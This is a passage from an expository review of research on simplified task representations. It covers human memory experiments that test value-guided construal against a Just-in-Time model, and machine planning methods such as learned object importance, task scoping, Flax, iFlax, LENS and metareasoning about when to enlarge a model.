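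In the first falling-ball experiment, 220 people saw a still picture of a ball above a set of obstacles and predicted where it would land. After a third of the trials, they saw one of the obstacles in two positions and had to say which was the original. Chen and colleagues set the simulation's randomness using a separate group's judgments of which obstacles the ball would hit. They then adjusted the rate of forgetting to fit the recall data.

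The two models' predictions were again very similar. After controlling for the Just-in-Time predictions, there was almost no remaining variation in recall that value-guided construal could explain, with a partial correlation of 0.08. The Just-in-Time model's partial correlation was 0.49 after controlling for value-guided construal.

People might remember whatever they looked at. To test this, the researchers ran a version with 100 people in which the ball could pass through some of the obstacles as if they were painted on the wall. Participants remembered obstacles less well when the ball could pass through them, and this was mainly true of obstacles near the start of the ball's path. Another 100 people saw scenes with a pair of teleporters. Swapping the entrance and exit changed the ball's path but hardly changed the picture. People chose the correct position 69% of the time for obstacles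 that the ball hit, and did no better than chance for the others.

The follow-up, with 50 people, used scenes in which the two models make opposite predictions. Some obstacles were certain to deflect the ball, but it would almost certainly have landed in the same bucket, out of five, without them. The ball had only about an even chance of hitting the others, but hitting one would change which bucket it landed in. Value-guided construal predicts that people will remember the second kind better. They remembered the first kind better, as the Just-in-Time model predicts. Chen and colleagues kept the model's settings from the earlier experiment rather than fitting them to these results.

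This is strong evidence against value-guided construal as an account of what people remember after predicting a ball's path. The implications for planning are less clear, because the theory was developed for people who use a construal to decide what to do, and these participants had no action to choose. An observer can also still use the theory to judge how good a construal is, even if people build construals in some other way.

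### When gradual construction is inefficient

Chen and colleagues also compared the computation each method needs on 40 randomly generated mazes. They added up the length of the route, a penalty for each position examined during the search, and a penalty for each object in the construal. The methods were the Just-in-Time model, an adapted version of value-guided construal, a planner that included every object, and a planner that used a random construal.

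An example with invented numbers shows how the charges affect the comparison. The last three columns give the totals for different charges per position and per object, and the lowest total is the best:

| Method | Route length | Positions examined | Objects | Charges 0.01 and 1 | Charges 0 and 0.5 | Charges 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just-in-Time | 14 | 90 | 2 | 16.9 | 15.0 | 23.2 |
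| Value-guided construal | 12 | 6,000 | 3 | 75.0 | 13.5 | 612.3 |
| Every object | 12 | 60 | 7 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 18.7 |

In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the Just-in-Time model performed best for most combinations of penalties on computation and objects. Value-guided construal performed best only when there was no penalty on computation and the penalty on objects was low. When the penalty on computation was high and the penalty on objects was low, the planner that included everything performed best, probably because it plans only once, while the Just-in-Time model has to plan again each time it finds an obstacle.

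The Just-in-Time model also included fewer objects on average than value-guided construal. It needs to represent only the objects that affect the route it is following, whereas a value-guided construal has to include objects whose omission would make a worse route look attractive.

In all these tests, the scene remains visible and stays still apart from one moving object, and only a few obstacles matter. Objects affect each other only when they are close together, so searching near the simulated position is enough. If a switch in one corner of a maze opened a gate in another, the model could reach the closed gate without anything directing its search to the switch. The model also has to be told from the start which object to follow. Chen and colleagues suggest that in familiar places people may combine this local search with knowledge from earlier trips, such as which landmarks to think of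 when crossing their home town.

### A library of ready-made models

Most machine planners slow down sharply as the number of objects grows, which is a practical reason to simplify the problem. *Time-Critical Dynamic Decision Making*, by Yanping Xiang and Kim-Leng Poh (1999), describes a way to choose the model and the computing time together. Its example is the treatment of cardiac arrest. Brain damage becomes likely if the patient goes without effective circulation for more than five minutes, so both the treatment and the calculation have to be fast.

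Their full model covers three points in time, a minute apart, and includes the patient's heart rhythm, the blood flow to the brain and any brain damage. A simpler model might omit brain damage or the middle point in time. Ideally, the controller would choose the model with the highest value of

expected utility of the model's best decision − cost of the time needed to solve it

Xiang and Poh call this direct approach intractable. In their practical version, the system stores a library of models. For each computing time t, it finds Q(t), the highest utility available from any stored model that it can solve within t. If the system has already committed a time t₀, the value of extending it to t is

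[Q(t) − Q(t₀)] − [cost of t − cost of t₀]

The system chooses the time with the highest value, then the best model it can solve in that time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the library contains three models:

| Model | Seconds to solve | Utility | Net utility if a second costs 0.2 | Net utility if a second costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 5 | 70 | 69 | 65 |
| Medium | 20 | 82 | 78 | 62 |
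| Full | 90 | 85 | 67 | −5 |

If each second subtracts 0.2 points, extending the time from 5 seconds to 20 is worth 12 − 3 = 9 points, and extending it from 5 seconds to 90 is worth 15 − 17 = −2, so the system should use the medium model. If each second subtracts 1 point, it should use the coarse model.

This works only if the utilities reflect results in the full problem. A model that omits brain damage may predict an excellent outcome for that reason alone. A designer could avoid this by testing every stored model against the full one in advance, but the resulting scores might be wrong for an unusual patient. Xiang and Poh report no experiments, so the size of this error is unknown.

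### Adding objects until a plan works

A system can learn to build a suitable model for each new problem instead of storing models. *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot that knows about thousands of objects but needs only potatoes, pots and forks to boil potatoes. The method uses a graph neural network, which treats objects as points and their relations as links. The network gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the planner is to need it.

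The planner starts with the objects the goal mentions and those whose scores are above a high threshold. It looks for a plan using only these objects, then checks any plan it finds against the full problem. If it finds no plan, or the plan fails the check, the system lowers the threshold to add more objects and tries again. For example, the planner can't find a plan to open a door if the key is missing from the selected objects, and if an obstacle is missing, it finds a plan that fails the check.

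In one example, a robot has to stack block B on block D. The first model contains only B and D and fails because block A is on top of B. The second adds A and succeeds without block C. Since every score is above zero, the threshold eventually falls low enough to include everything. The method will therefore solve any problem that the underlying planner can solve, given enough time.

To train the network, the researchers need to know which objects matter. They take small problems and remove one object at a time, leaving it out if the planner can still solve the problem. This requires the heavy computation that the paradox describes, because the planner runs many times on nearly complete models, but only during training and on easy problems.

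The procedure can miss a smaller set, much as the one-step rule misses A and B. Silver and colleagues imagine a task where the only action is to destroy widgets and the goal is for the number of widgets to be divisible by ten. If there are ten widgets at the start, removing any one of them from the model makes the problem unsolvable, so the procedure keeps all ten, although an empty model would also work.

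They trained the network on 40 small problems in each of nine domains and tested it on 10 much larger ones. The table gives the average planning time in seconds for the problems solved within two minutes, with the failure rate in brackets:

| Domain | Number of objects | All objects | Learned scores | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 200–400 | 24.5 (0%) | 0.5 (0%) | 56.6 (29%) |
| Blocks | 100–150 | 7.5 (0%) | 0.6 (0%) | 50.0 (0%) |
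| Logistics | 130–160 | 8.6 (0%) | 6.4 (0%) | 42.1 (0%) |
| Triangle Tireworld | 2,601–2,809 | 24.6 (1%) | 4.4 (8%) | 44.1 (29%) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 13–18 | 3.2 (0%) | 3.4 (0%) | 3.5 (0%) |
| Simulated robot arm | 1,003 | none solved | 2.1 (0%) | none solved |

In the last column, the system adds objects in random order. In every domain in the table that the full planner could solve, this took longer than planning with all the objects from the start. Searching for a simplification therefore saves time only if the system has a good way to choose which objects to add first. Solving the Tower of Hanoi requires every object, so the learned scores don't help there, but computing them adds very little time.

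Checking a plan against the full problem confirms that it works but not that it is the best one. Identical objects also get the same score, so if a recipe needs three eggs and the kitchen has thirty, the model includes either all thirty or none.

### Removing only what cannot matter

Task scoping, a method from Kumar and colleagues, needs no training and preserves the best plans. It removes only the facts and actions it can prove irrelevant. It starts with the facts in the goal, finds the actions that could change them, and then checks what those actions require. If a requirement already holds and none of the relevant actions could disturb it, the method ignores it. Otherwise it adds the requirement to the relevant facts and repeats the process.

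Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a playroom in which an agent can frighten a toy monkey by throwing a ball at a bell while music is playing. A green button starts the music but works only when the lights are on. The agent can ignore the button and the lights if the music is already playing, but not otherwise.

In practice, the work grows roughly with the number of facts times the number of actions, not with the number of possible states. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, the task of making a bed had about 10¹³⁵ states, but scoping took only four seconds. Some of the total times, in seconds, were:

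| Problem | Planning without scoping | Scoping and planning |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, making a bed | 3,450 | 212 |
| Minecraft, dyeing wool | 168 | 5.1 |
| Satellite, largest problem | 689 | 105 |
| DriverLog, smallest problem | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Gripper, smallest problem | 1.45 | 1.69 |

Scoping increased the total time on the last two problems. It found nothing to remove in Gripper, and in DriverLog the reduction saved less time than scoping took. The larger gains come partly from the choice of problems. Kumar and colleagues created the Minecraft tasks themselves and added irrelevant material to the Satellite and DriverLog problems, because standard competition problems contain little of it.

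Task scoping avoids the paradox because it only checks whether a detail could affect the best plan, not how much the detail is worth. It can often do this using the structure of the problem. However, it also keeps details that make very little difference. A driver in a hurry might ignore a set of traffic lights that could add five seconds to the journey, but task scoping would have to include them.

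### Recovering from a bad simplification

If the scores are slightly wrong, Silver and colleagues' method can leave out an essential object, and the planner may then search for a long time before it can establish that no plan exists without it. Flax, the system in Du, Li and colleagues' *Fast Task Planning with Neuro-Symbolic Relaxation* (2025), therefore allows only a short time for planning with the highest-scoring objects. If that fails, it solves an easier version of the full problem and adds every object that appears in the resulting rough plan.

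They tested Flax on mazes in which a robot has to move boxes out of its way. The robot can push heavy boxes, and either push or carry light ones. Flax simplifies the problem by removing all the light boxes. What remains is usually enough to show which corridors and heavy boxes matter. Flax then adds any objects closely connected to those in the rough plan, such as a box on a square that the robot needs to cross. Compared with Silver and colleagues' method, Flax raised the average success rate by about 21% and reduced planning time by about 18%.

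Flax still responds to every failure by adding objects. Du, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints*, point out that when a planner runs out of time, the model may lack an essential object or may already contain too many useless ones. Adding objects helps in the first case and makes the second worse. Their system, iFlax, doesn't try to find out which has happened. It runs three responses in parallel:

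- "Repair" adds the objects from a rough plan to the current model.
- "Restart" discards the current model and builds a new one from the rough plan.
- "Rollback" returns to the previous, smaller model and adds objects one at a time.

They also changed how the network learns. Earlier systems learned from plans for complete problems but then had to work with models that their own scores had simplified. iFlax learns from plans that it finds in its own simplified models. The results for the largest mazes, with a limit of 40 seconds, were:

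| Planner | Failures, easy mazes | Failures, hardest mazes | Average seconds, hardest mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 0% | 100% | 40.0 |
| Silver and colleagues' method | 14% | 53% | 24.4 |
| Flax | 3% | 39% | 23.8 |
| iFlax | 0% | 7% | 7.8 |

The averages count each failure as the full 40 seconds. On the easy mazes, simplifying made two of the methods less reliable than using every object. Across all the mazes, Flax failed 14.0% of the time. Adding only iFlax's three responses lowered this to 8.6%, changing only the training lowered it to 12.3%, and making both changes, as iFlax does, lowered it to 2.8%.

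Of 21,000 maze runs, iFlax solved 17,030 without any of the three responses. Restart solved 2,601 of the others, Rollback 781 and Repair 227, and 361 remained unsolved, so excess objects were probably a more common problem than missing ones. Because the responses run at the same time, elapsed time understates how much computation they use. The system also depends on hand-written rules for each type of problem. Other ways of simplifying the hardest mazes raised the failure rate from 7% to between 13% and 17%.

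*LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) avoids training on each type of problem by asking a general-purpose AI model that interprets text and images to choose which objects to consider. It can leave objects out or merge several into one, such as a tray and the things on it. Each request to the model takes about two seconds. In one simulated task, a robot had to push a letter-shaped block to a target among other blocks. With seven objects, a controller that considered all of them needed more than 4,000 seconds on average, while LENS took between about 40 and 135 seconds however many objects there were. With two to four objects, there was little difference.

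If the planner fails, LENS gives the AI model its previous choice and prompts it for a new one. On a physical robot, LENS eventually succeeded in 80% of trials, and the successes were spread over three rounds of choices. LENS detects that an attempt failed, but not why. For one kind of planner, it responds to any timeout after 120 seconds by requesting a larger set of objects, which is wrong if the set was already too large. LENS also doesn't learn from one run to the next.

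### When to enlarge the model

In all of these systems, deciding how long to plan includes deciding when to change the model. Each model has its own performance profile. A small model tends to produce a plan quickly or not at all, while a large one may produce nothing for a long time and then a good plan. A controller could handle both decisions by adding the current model, m, to the state in Hansen and Zilberstein's method:

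V(q, m, t) = the larger of U(q, t) and the highest expected value, over all available models m′, of V(q′, m′, t + Δt), minus the cost of switching from m to m′

Here q has to measure how well the current plan works in the full problem, not in the model that produced it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has a 70% chance of containing everything the planner needs. If it does, the planner finds a plan within 2 seconds half the time, within 4 seconds 80% of the time, within 6 seconds 90% of the time and within 8 seconds 95% of the time. If it doesn't, the planner never finds one. The full model always gives a plan after 20 seconds. While the planner works on the small model without success, the chances change as follows:

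| Seconds without a plan | Chance that the small model is sufficient | Chance of a plan in the next 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 35% |
| 2 | 54% | 32% |
| 4 | 32% | 16% |
| 6 | 19% | 9% |

Finding a plan with the small model saves the 20 seconds that the full model would need, so another 2 seconds on the small model are worthwhile if the chance of success in that time is above 10%. The controller should therefore switch to the full model after 6 seconds. On average, it will have a plan after about 11.6 seconds, compared with 20 if it starts with the full model. If the full model took only 10 seconds, the controller should switch after 4 seconds. If the small model had only a one-in-ten chance of being sufficient, the controller should start with the full model, just as planning with all the objects was faster than adding them in random order.

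A deadline can reverse the order. If the plan has to be ready in 10 seconds, only the small model can help. If the deadline is 20 seconds away, the controller should start with the full model, because spending even 2 seconds on the small one first would make the full model finish too late. With 26 seconds, the controller can try the small model for 6 seconds and still have time for the full one.

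None of the tested systems calculates its switching time in this way. Their designers set the limits in advance, such as 120 seconds in LENS or the separate budgets for planning and recovery in iFlax. Xiang and Poh's method compares the value of different computing times, but it chooses a model once and doesn't revise the choice if the calculation goes badly. A designer could estimate the missing probabilities from earlier runs by recording how often each size of model is sufficient and how long the planner takes to find a plan.

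Enlarging the model can only add things the system already knows about. Silver and colleagues leave for future work the case where an agent doesn't know in advance which objects exist.
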